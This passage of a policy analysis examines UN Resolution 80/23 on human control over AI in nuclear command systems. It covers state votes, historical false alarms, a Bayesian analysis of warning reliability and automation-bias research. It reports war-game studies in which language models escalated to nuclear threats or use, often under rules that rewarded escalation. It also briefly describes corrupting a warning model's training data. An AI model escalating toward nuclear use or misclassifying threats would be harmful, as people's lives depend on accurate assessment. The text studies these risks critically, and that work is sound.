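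In a short speech recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico said that many governments had raised the subject and that failing to address it could lead to a "catastrophic scenario". It did not explain at length why national promises are not enough.

If software in one country mistook a research rocket for a missile and the country's leaders retaliated against a neighbour, fallout would drift over states that were not involved. Their governments would have had no say in choosing the software and no way to find out whether anyone had checked its warning. A private assurance between two nuclear powers is of little use to these governments, because they cannot ask what it covers or object when it lapses. With a published policy, they at least know what to expect and can notice when it changes.

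Zimbabwe made a similar argument when it explained its vote for the draft, saying that it wanted nuclear-weapon states to answer to the entire international community through the NPT's review conferences, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). According to ORF, states without nuclear weapons cannot verify how far AI has entered other countries' nuclear forces, and they say this complicates positive security assurances, the promises to help a state that comes under nuclear attack or threat. A government that relies on such a promise has good reason to ask how its protector would decide that an attack had happened.

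These arguments make a good case for publishing rules, but a weaker one for making them identical. A mistake can harm outsiders whichever country makes it, so every nuclear-armed state should have some check on its software. But France and India might need different checks because they organise their forces differently. The sponsors seem to have accepted this, since the resolution combines one general demand with separate national policies.

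States without nuclear weapons also wanted published doctrine long before AI became a concern. New Zealand told the committee that the nuclear-weapon states had become more willing to discuss transparency under the NPT, but that it had not yet seen them take new steps, such as publishing more figures on their weapons. Brazil said that the treaty still lacked an effective way to hold those states to account.

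Many of the sponsors' supporters want to abolish nuclear weapons, and a rule for handling them safely could look like acceptance of them. Mexico therefore said that governments should read the draft in the expectation of complete disarmament. Zimbabwe insisted that its vote did not endorse any use of the weapons. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition on disarmament to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

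### What Resolution 80/23 demands and what it urges

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants. Three of them contain the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

| Paragraph | Content | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI | Not named; in practice, every nuclear-armed state |
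| 2 | Urges states to adopt and publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice | "Nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" |
| 3 | Stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | States, in existing disarmament and treaty bodies |
| 4 | Puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the 2026 session | The General Assembly |

The first paragraph applies to systems, while Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition of NC3, the demand extends to early-warning satellites and the software that drafts strike plans. It also extends to automatic systems without AI, so it would cover a mechanism like Perimeter or a technical version of North Korea's automatic strike. But the Assembly does not define NC3, so a government that uses the term more narrowly, as China reportedly does, could conclude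 that the demand does not cover its warning software.

A person can also control a system without checking each of its outputs. A general who approves a warning model before it enters service, reads a monthly report on its errors and can switch it off could fairly claim to exercise control and oversight. Yet the model might still send a mistaken warning straight to the president without anyone examining it first. The Western formula of 2022 covers less of the system than the Assembly's demand, because it applies only to "critical" actions, but it requires a human to be involved in each one, which the Assembly's demand does not.

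In the second paragraph, the Assembly asks nuclear-weapon states to say publicly that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This could mean that software must not order a launch, which every government that has spoken on the subject could accept. It could also mean that software must not start the process that leads to a decision. Existing American warning software arguably starts that process already, since it raises alerts automatically. The first meaning is much more likely, but a government drafting a national policy would have to choose between them.

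The term "nuclear-weapon States" is also ambiguous. Under the NPT it means five countries, but in the same debates India called itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state, and North Korea said that its constitution gives it that status. The paragraph might therefore apply to those five, to all nine states that have nuclear weapons, or to whichever states claim the title. The last reading would probably exclude Israel, which does not admit to having the weapons.

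The resolution partly allows for secrecy. States may report to international forums voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", but grammatically that exception applies only to the reporting, not to the request to publish a policy. The lack of a security exception for publication gives a cautious government only minor cause for concern, because the Assembly only *urges* publication and leaves the content to each state. A page that named who checks a warning, without describing the sensors, would largely meet the request.

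The hardest requirement in the paragraph to meet is probably "operationalizing". All five NPT nuclear-weapon states have affirmed human control in some form, but none has explained publicly how it puts that control into practice when AI contributes to a warning.

The sixth paragraph of the preamble lists technical faults that could lead AI to produce misleading results, including "automation biases impacting training data". Automation bias is a habit of the people who use a system, so it is odd to present it as a flaw in the data. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. It thought the wording confused general computer security with problems specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

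The preamble also notes earlier promises by Britain and France to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. For the United States, it cites only the narrower understanding with China, although the United States had signed the same 2022 paper as Britain and France. The drafters may simply have wanted to mention each country once.

### The vote and the explanations

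The United Nations transcript records that the committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, on 31 October 2025, although Klare dates the vote to 6 November. The full Assembly voted 118 to 9 a month later, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

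The governments whose explanations appear below objected to the wording or to the forum the Assembly proposed for the subject. None of them rejected the principle that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

| State | Vote | Stated reason | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text omits AI's potential benefits for NC3 | Wording |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with key terms undefined; mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons | Wording and forum |
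| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS | Probably wording |
| India | Abstained | Concepts not yet agreed; AI could improve NC3 | Wording |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores risks outside NC3 and differences in what states disclose | Wording |
| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities not in balance | Wording |

France spoke for the three Western governments on 31 October. RSIS summarises their objection as the text's failure to reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They have a point, because the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention warning systems. ORF's analysts think that more accurate processing could reduce false alarms, which the sponsors fear. But the resolution does not discourage such uses. Its demand for human control over systems "that integrate" AI assumes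 that states will build them.

The complaint about balance also does not explain a vote against, since Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint and voted in favour, while Japan made it and abstained. The second paragraph, however, contains a request for Britain, France and the United States to publish policies, but no request to the other three. The three Western governments probably also disliked having the Assembly set requirements for their nuclear doctrine, though this is not in the summary of their explanation.

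Russia's reasons were broader. It said that separating nuclear AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive. It also said that states still lack a shared definition of AI, let alone of human control, so any commitment made now would be speculative and open to many interpretations. That is a fair description of the first paragraph, but the third calls on states to develop the common understandings that Russia finds missing. Russia could have supported the third paragraph and asked for a separate vote on the rest. It would prefer a discussion mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. But by one analyst's reading of its national report, Russia has also put aside risk reduction within the group of five, so there is no obvious forum for that discussion.

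Pakistan abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted for the preamble's paragraph on technical faults and for the decision to return to the subject in 2026, so it did not object to the UN as a forum. It wanted a text that also covered decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems outside NC3, which it said could cause escalation in regions where nuclear weapons exist.

Seven states voted against even that decision to return to the subject, the mildest part of the text, and 43 abstained. Better wording elsewhere would probably not have been enough for those seven, at least. The paragraph on technical faults received 94 votes in favour, compared with 115 for the whole draft, which suggests that other states shared Switzerland's doubts.

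China's reasons are harder to establish, because RSIS reports only that they resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states. But on 30 October, when explaining its opposition to a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament, China complained that some countries wanted to turn transparency measures into uniform standards. This complaint fits China's general preference for voluntary openness, although Resolution 80/23 lets each state decide the content of the policies.

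Israel explained its votes on other nuclear drafts on 30 October and 3 November but did not mention this one. North Korea also spoke on 30 October, to reject paragraphs that called for its disarmament.

### Allies on different sides

Japan relies on American nuclear protection and is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. It praised Mexico's willingness to revise the draft, called the topic important and said it wanted to continue the discussion, but abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. A Japanese government that hopes to influence Washington has a reason not to vote for a text that Washington opposes, but Japan did not give this as its motive.

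Australia is also protected by the United States but voted for the resolution, so an alliance with Washington evidently did not determine how a government voted. Australia said that the resolution sent a signal about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that other countries still expected openness about doctrine. It also wanted nuclear-weapon states to be integral to any further discussion because they manage the risk.

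The 118 states that voted for the resolution did not agree on how much of the nuclear chain it covers. In its explanation, Australia spoke of control over the *decision*, which is as narrow as the understanding between Biden and Xi. Iran, which also voted in favour, spoke of "meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making", a phrase that does not appear in the resolution. Zimbabwe wanted the weapons themselves to remain under total human control. Switzerland said that the text did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field, or set out how the follow-up work should proceed.

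### The companion resolution and the Geneva exchanges

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on AI in the military domain generally, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. According to Klare, the resolution asks states to address both the opportunities and the challenges of military AI, including legal, humanitarian and ethical ones. It is more balanced than the nuclear text and makes no demands about any state's nuclear command.

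Britain and France are on neither list, so they almost certainly voted for the resolution on military AI. This suggests that they objected to Resolution 80/23 because it told them what to publish about nuclear weapons, not because they oppose discussing military AI in the General Assembly. Iran supported Resolution 80/23, whose duties fell on other countries, but abstained on the military AI resolution, which concerned every army, including its own.

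The United States opposed both resolutions. It had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, but in 2025 it warned that the new one could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, as Klare reports. The sponsors could not have met this objection by redrafting, because it was to the forum. In the same session, the United States opposed a new group of disarmament experts because of the expense, but cost can hardly explain its vote on the nuclear resolution. Mexico had pointed out that its draft required no money and created no new body.

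In the companion resolution, the Assembly set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise them for it that autumn. Governments met in June, without the United States, to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and possible next steps. Informal exchanges produce no binding text and are useful mainly because they get governments to explain their positions, as China, India and Russia did in speeches or papers.

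The First Committee returned to the subject in October 2026. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on keeping human control. Pakistan warned that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain. PressAfrik does not mention a new vote on nuclear command. The 2025 resolution had reserved a place on the agenda but did not oblige anyone to table another text. Work on autonomous weapons continued separately, with 163 states supporting a General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

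### Other attempts in 2024 and 2026

The summits in The Hague and South Korea belong to a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Unlike in the General Assembly, a host government negotiates a document, and states that agree with it endorse it. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed the 2024 document, the *Blueprint for Action*, which includes a clause on actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

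A year later the first three voted against Resolution 80/23 and Pakistan abstained. The American change might be due to a new president. The British and French votes are better evidence of what the obstacle was, because both governments had endorsed human control in the *Blueprint* and neither has since withdrawn its own pledge. The resolution differed from the *Blueprint* by asking for publication and by departing from the wording the two governments preferred. Their votes suggest that they objected to the form of the commitment, and that a resolution built on the *Blueprint*'s clause might have won their support or at least their abstention. But the sponsors would have learned little from such a resolution, because the three Western governments had already published that formula in 2022.

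The summits also have a weakness, because governments can decline to endorse their documents, as the United States and China did at the third summit in Spain in February 2026. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik.

The NPT's review conference was the obvious place for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to report on Resolution 80/23 and for other members to question them. It ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), so no language on AI in its drafts could become an agreed commitment. The national reports submitted by Russia, France and the United States are still the conference's most useful product on this subject. They contain statements of human control that each government wrote itself and could publish without anyone else's agreement. The next review conference is several years away, and India, Israel and Pakistan would be absent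 from it.

Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 states that have ratified the nuclear ban treaty asked nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control. They made the appeal on 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference in New York, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. ETV Bharat (2026) adds that they warned of the risks of bringing AI and other new technologies into nuclear command and control.

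Fewer states support this appeal than Resolution 80/23, which won 118 votes, including those of Australia and Switzerland, which have not joined the ban treaty. The nuclear-armed states also deny the authority of the body that issued the appeal. France told the First Committee in 2025 that the ban treaty is incompatible with the NPT, and Pakistan and Israel said that it does not contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them. A call for human control is more likely to persuade these governments when it comes from a country like Australia, which shares some of their views on deterrence.

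### What an expectation is worth

Critics can point out that these texts bind no state that has nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands". The ban treaty binds only its members, who have already given up nuclear arms. A government that voted against Resolution 80/23 can answer any later complaint by pointing to its vote. The resolution may even have done some harm, because the three governments that had promised the most on human control are now on record as voting against a text about it. A reader who knows only the result could easily conclude that Britain and France want machines to decide.

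RSIS makes the common argument that a non-binding text can still create expectations about how a responsible state behaves, and that four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states presumably opposed this one because they expected it to have some effect. The argument is plausible but does not prove much, since governments also vote against texts they consider badly written or pointless. Better evidence is that Pakistan and Israel consistently take care to deny that the ban treaty could become customary law. They would not need to do so if they thought such texts had no influence.

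The statements that states have published since the draft began to circulate are more informative. Mexico started consultations in July 2025. In October and November, India said that humans would take decisions on nuclear use, and Pakistan said that only humans should take them. Both made these statements in the committee's debates or in explanations of vote on the resolution. Neither country submits NPT reports, so the draft gave them an occasion to speak that they would otherwise have lacked. Russia opposed the resolution but affirmed human involvement in its national report a few months later. The link to the resolution is weaker in Russia's case because the NPT process required that report anyway.

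An expectation of this kind is practical because outsiders can check part of it. A diplomat in Mexico City cannot inspect a Russian warning centre but can find out whether Russia has published a policy, compare this year's wording with last year's, and ask at the next session why a phrase has disappeared. Such questions have limited force, but a government that has to answer them every year will probably think harder before dropping a promise.

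So far, however, the new statements mostly concern authorisation, on which the nuclear-armed states already agreed. None of them explains who examines an AI-generated warning or what that person can see. The resolution has made it somewhat more awkward for a nuclear-armed state to stay silent about the final decision, but Israel and North Korea still have. Nobody has yet published the practical measures requested in the resolution's second paragraph.

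## Does human control have to cover strategic assessment?

Commitments to human control differ on whether they cover the judgement that an attack is under way. A narrow interpretation covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A wider one also covers the assessment of events, on the grounds that a leader who acts on a machine's assessment has little control because it largely determines the decision. Much of the dispute is about the word "informing", which some commitments include and others omit.

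| Text | What humans must control | Does it cover strategic assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India's statements, 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act, 2024 | "Execution" of the president's decisions | No |
| China's white paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Probably not |
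| Western joint paper, 2022, and *Blueprint for Action*, 2024 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes, where the action is critical |
| US national report, 2026 | "Informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but perhaps only at one point |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if these include warning, though nobody has to check each output |

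The United States has accepted both the narrow wording, which covers only the final decision, and the broader wording, which also covers "informing" it, so part of the conflict is between its own texts. Governments seldom defend the narrow wording in public, but there is a decent case for it. A rule about the final decision concerns one person and one act, so it is fairly clear what would break it. The term "informing" has no such boundary, and a strict reading would require officers to redo by hand what warning computers have done for decades. Each extra approval would also take time the leader may need.

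One argument for extending human control to strategic assessment is that AI advice can shape decisions that humans formally make. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI agents in war games, warns that officials may come to rely on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation". The adviser would then, in effect, be making the decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control over nuclear use, but notes that large language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

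### What AI could add to a warning and what it could get wrong

Su and colleagues note that AI could process sensor data faster than people and so detect an attack or unusual activity earlier, which might leave leaders more time. A model that detected a launch ninety seconds sooner would matter to a president who had ten minutes to decide. But the president would benefit from that time only if the armed forces didn't use it to speed up their own preparations.

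AI might also catch signals that people miss. Su and colleagues describe a fear of false negatives, where a warning system fails to report an attack, such as a fast, stealthy strike with precise conventional weapons. A government with few warheads has the most reason to worry, since one missed attack could destroy much of its force.

Adding a person does not always correct the machine, either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A rule allowing an officer to overrule the software would therefore not have saved the passengers.

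The main argument against AI in assessment is that it has few real nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues expect this shortage to push developers towards language models, but many experts doubt the advice such models would give in a fast-moving crisis. The shortage affects estimating intent more than detecting launches. Countries launch missiles and space rockets often enough to train a program to recognise a launch, but there is no comparable record of governments deciding to start a nuclear war, so a program that estimates intent has to extrapolate from conventional wars, exercises and fiction.

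Errors can also be hard to detect. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyber governance, who argued in 2025 that people would doubt the conclusions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency. Those doubts could lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning as easily as a false one. Opacity also makes tampering more dangerous. If an adversary corrupted the training data so that the model classified one type of missile plume as harmless, the operators might not find out until the model missed a real attack.

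The remaining worry is automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Missile warning is close to the worst case because the system correctly reports no attack almost every day, so its operators have years to learn to trust it and hardly any practice in noticing its errors.

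Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that existing AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. The risk of too much information supports the view that human control must cover strategic assessment, but it is also a problem for that view. If a commitment to human control means that every sensor reading goes to the president, he will be worse informed than if a competent officer had sorted the readings first.

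### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computer screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites and learned that no sensor had detected a launch. Test data simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system.

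The computers correctly processed test data describing an attack that did not exist, and the screens did not show where the data came from. The officers held back because they could check the sensors through a separate channel. If they had seen only the computers' conclusion, they would have had nothing to compare it with. People had also caused the problem by loading the test data, so the episode supports the case for independent evidence more than the case for human judgement as such.

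In the better-known Soviet case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when Oko, the Soviet satellite system, reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile plumes.

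Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He thought that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and that nobody would start a war with five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He described the odds as about even. Su and colleagues use the case to show how dangerous a partly automated system can be when it is immature or insufficiently tested.

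Petrov's report kept a false assessment from reaching leaders as a confirmed one, which is what human control over assessment would mean in practice. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors would probably have wanted more than a satellite signal before launching.

Neither system used AI in the modern sense. A program trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have rejected the signal before Petrov saw it. But the reflection that caused Oko's false alarm depended on an unusual alignment of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields, and rare conditions are the ones most likely to be missing from training data. The program would also have needed Petrov's knowledge of how Americans would probably begin a war, which engineers could have supplied only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

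### How likely is an alarm to be real?

An alarm from a warning system that is 99% accurate may be far less than 99% certain, but a leader who hears the accuracy figure may assume the two are the same. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 checks when there is no attack. These figures are invented, since no government publishes real ones.

If the chance that an attack is under way at any given check in peacetime is 1 in 10 million, a billion checks would include about 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

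Now suppose a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000. A billion checks would include 100,000 attacks. The system would catch 99,000 of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 91% of the 109,000 alarms would be real.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm (the prior), then:

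- Chance that an alarm is real = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.00001 × (1 − *p*))

| Prior chance of an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 91% |

The sensors and software are identical in all four rows, and only the prior changes. Satellites cannot measure the prior, so either a person or a program has to set it by judging the rival's aims, its doctrine and the state of the crisis.

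The narrow view has a problem when software supplies the prior, combines it with the sensor data and gives the president a 91% probability of an attack. The president still makes the final decision, but without knowing about the assumption that raised the figure from 1% to 91%, which he or she might have disputed. The president may even count the crisis twice, becoming more certain of an attack because relations are terrible when the 91% already accounts for that.

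The same arithmetic applies to Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. With the crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds that the attack is real then fall by a factor of 50, and the probability drops to about 17%. Knowing this about American strategy would have helped more than any plausible improvement to the satellites.

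The calculation also shows how AI could improve warning. Raising the share of attacks caught from 99% to 99.9% would leave the peacetime figure at about 1%, but cutting false alarms tenfold, to 1 in a million checks, would raise it to about 9%. If AI could cut false alarms that far, officers would face fewer of them and have better reason to act on the alarms that remained.

A second sensor, which the American two-sensor rule requires, helps much more. If it has the same error rates as the first and fails independently, two alarms raise the peacetime probability of a real attack from 1% to about 99.9%. If one AI model misreads both sensors in the same way, the probability stays near 1%. Keeping the two assessments separate until a person has seen both may therefore matter more than having a person approve the combined result.

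### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave in invented crises, and the results look alarming at first. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, eight AI agents each ran a fictional country for fourteen turns, each representing a day. The same model controlled all eight agents in each simulation. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). The agents chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes.

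All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the neutral scenario. Arms races developed, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. One model was an early version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and the researchers treated it separately because nobody would expect to deploy it. They also warned that their prompts probably influenced the behaviour. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

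*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, describes the most widely reported recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

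Press reports differ on what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, also describes the signalling as threatening nuclear strikes. Jacobs, in the technology site TechSpot's article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, writes that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

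Both versions have a basis in the paper, because Payne reports 95% for two separate results:

| Result | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling (alerts, posturing or demonstrations) | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level labelled tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level labelled strategic nuclear threat | 76% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | Three cases, two of them caused by an accident rule |

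The second figure may overstate actual use. Payne numbered the options and counted anything at 450 or above as tactical use. But a strategic nuclear threat scores 850 and a final nuclear warning 950, so a model that jumped straight to a threat would seem to count as having used a weapon. In 86% of the games, the simulation replaced at least one of the models' choices with a more escalatory one to imitate accidents. Jacobs also misreads this figure, as the share of games in which models went beyond what was appropriate by their own reasoning.

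The scoring matters more than either point because it rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which Payne finds remarkable. The rules penalised concessions, which is a simpler explanation than Payne's suggestion that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model.

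Two of the results bear on assessment. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A nuclear warning also comes with a deadline, but Payne could not separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, so this is weak evidence about time pressure. It does show that a model that looks cautious in one test can behave very differently in another.

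The models also usually predicted their opponents well, but sometimes failed when it mattered most. In one game, Gemini forecast a large conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into full nuclear war. A mistake like this would barely change an average accuracy score. A human analyst could have made it too, since the forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record.

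Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, instead wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and put different countries in the role of decision-maker. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these choices were threats.

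That range is far below Payne's figures. The two studies used mostly different models and measured different things. A game of many turns gives a model more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does. Jensen and colleagues also attached no reward to escalation. The gap between the results is a good reason not to quote any of these percentages as the tendency of "AI" to escalate to nuclear use.

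The researchers' more useful finding is that when they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Some disagreement was inevitable because they shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. Still, an officer who asks such a model once sees only one of several answers it might have given and cannot tell whether it would give the same one again. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a real difference between countries or a stereotype in the training data, and the researchers did not design the experiment to distinguish between the two.

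None of these studies tested a missile-warning system. A warning system classifies signals from satellites and radars, while the models in these experiments read a written description of a crisis and chose what a leader should do. No officers checked their work. How often a model escalated in the games therefore doesn't indicate how well it would distinguish a rocket plume from sunlight. The simulations are relevant to a narrower use, in which staff ask a language model to summarise intelligence, estimate an adversary's intentions or draft options. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist whom Jacobs quotes, says it is uncertain how far the major powers have brought AI into actual military decisions. He expects very short deadlines to give planners a stronger incentive to rely on it.

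### Do trained people trust the machine too much?

Human control over assessment would be easy to defend if people reliably caught the software's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues tested how often they do. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

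The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets' trials and 18% of the public's ended in a switch to its answer, as estimated from the researchers' statistical model.

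Fewer than one in ten is encouraging, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers will simply follow a computer's advice. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. That is sensible, but it makes them depend on whoever certifies the system, and officers in a warning centre will presumably be told that theirs has passed every test.

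The study also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures should be read cautiously as evidence that people distrust good software much more often than they trust bad software. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures probably include many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

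This task differs greatly from work in a warning centre. Cadets are not experienced officers, nothing terrible happened if they were wrong, and they could see the aircraft for themselves. The two surveys were three years apart, and the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. It also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no alert. In missile warning, an officer would make this error by ignoring other signs of an attack because the software had raised no alarm.

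Overall, the evidence favours the wide view, but in a more limited form than the word "informing" suggests. People add something to an assessment when they have evidence or knowledge that the software did not use, as the officers did in 1979 and Petrov did in 1983. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion adds only formal approval. Human control therefore needs someone who can see the separate sensor reports, knows what prior the assessment assumes and is allowed to refuse to pass the assessment on, but it does not need a person at every step of the calculation.

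### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Direct tests of people and software working together would help most. A government could give serving warning officers realistic simulated data and crisis deadlines. Some crews would work without AI, some would see its conclusion first, and some would record their own judgement before seeing it. The software would also run alone. Researchers would insert rare attacks, false signals and deliberate software errors, then count the missed attacks and false alarms in each group. If crews that judged first caught more of the software's errors without missing more attacks, that would give the wide view the support it now lacks.

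Such tests could compare arrangements but could not prove any of them safe. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 checks with no false alarms. Engineers can run that many cases on software, but not with crews of officers. Governments would also want to keep the results secret, because an adversary could learn from them how to deceive the system.

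Official lists of functions closed to AI would reveal less and would give "informing" a definite meaning. A government might rule out software that merges two sensor reports before an officer has seen each one, sends a leader an estimate of the enemy's intent that no named person has approved, or gives a single percentage without showing the prior probability behind it. Two governments could then disagree about a specific function instead of the meaning of a word. Supporters of the narrow view would have to explain why software should be allowed to do one of these things, and supporters of the wide view would have to admit that some steps, such as classifying a heat plume, can safely be left to a machine.

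If software alone detected launches better in the tests than any crew of people and software, requiring an officer's approval at that step would be hard to justify. Somebody would still have to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, because no exercise can measure how often a real government in a crisis chooses to start a nuclear war.

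## How much of targeting may be automated?

Governments agree much less about automated targeting than about who may order a nuclear strike. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so promising that a human will make that decision barely affects the armed forces' daily operations. But an army at war may choose hundreds of targets a day. Software already helps to find them, and an army that gave it up would immediately lose an advantage over its enemy.

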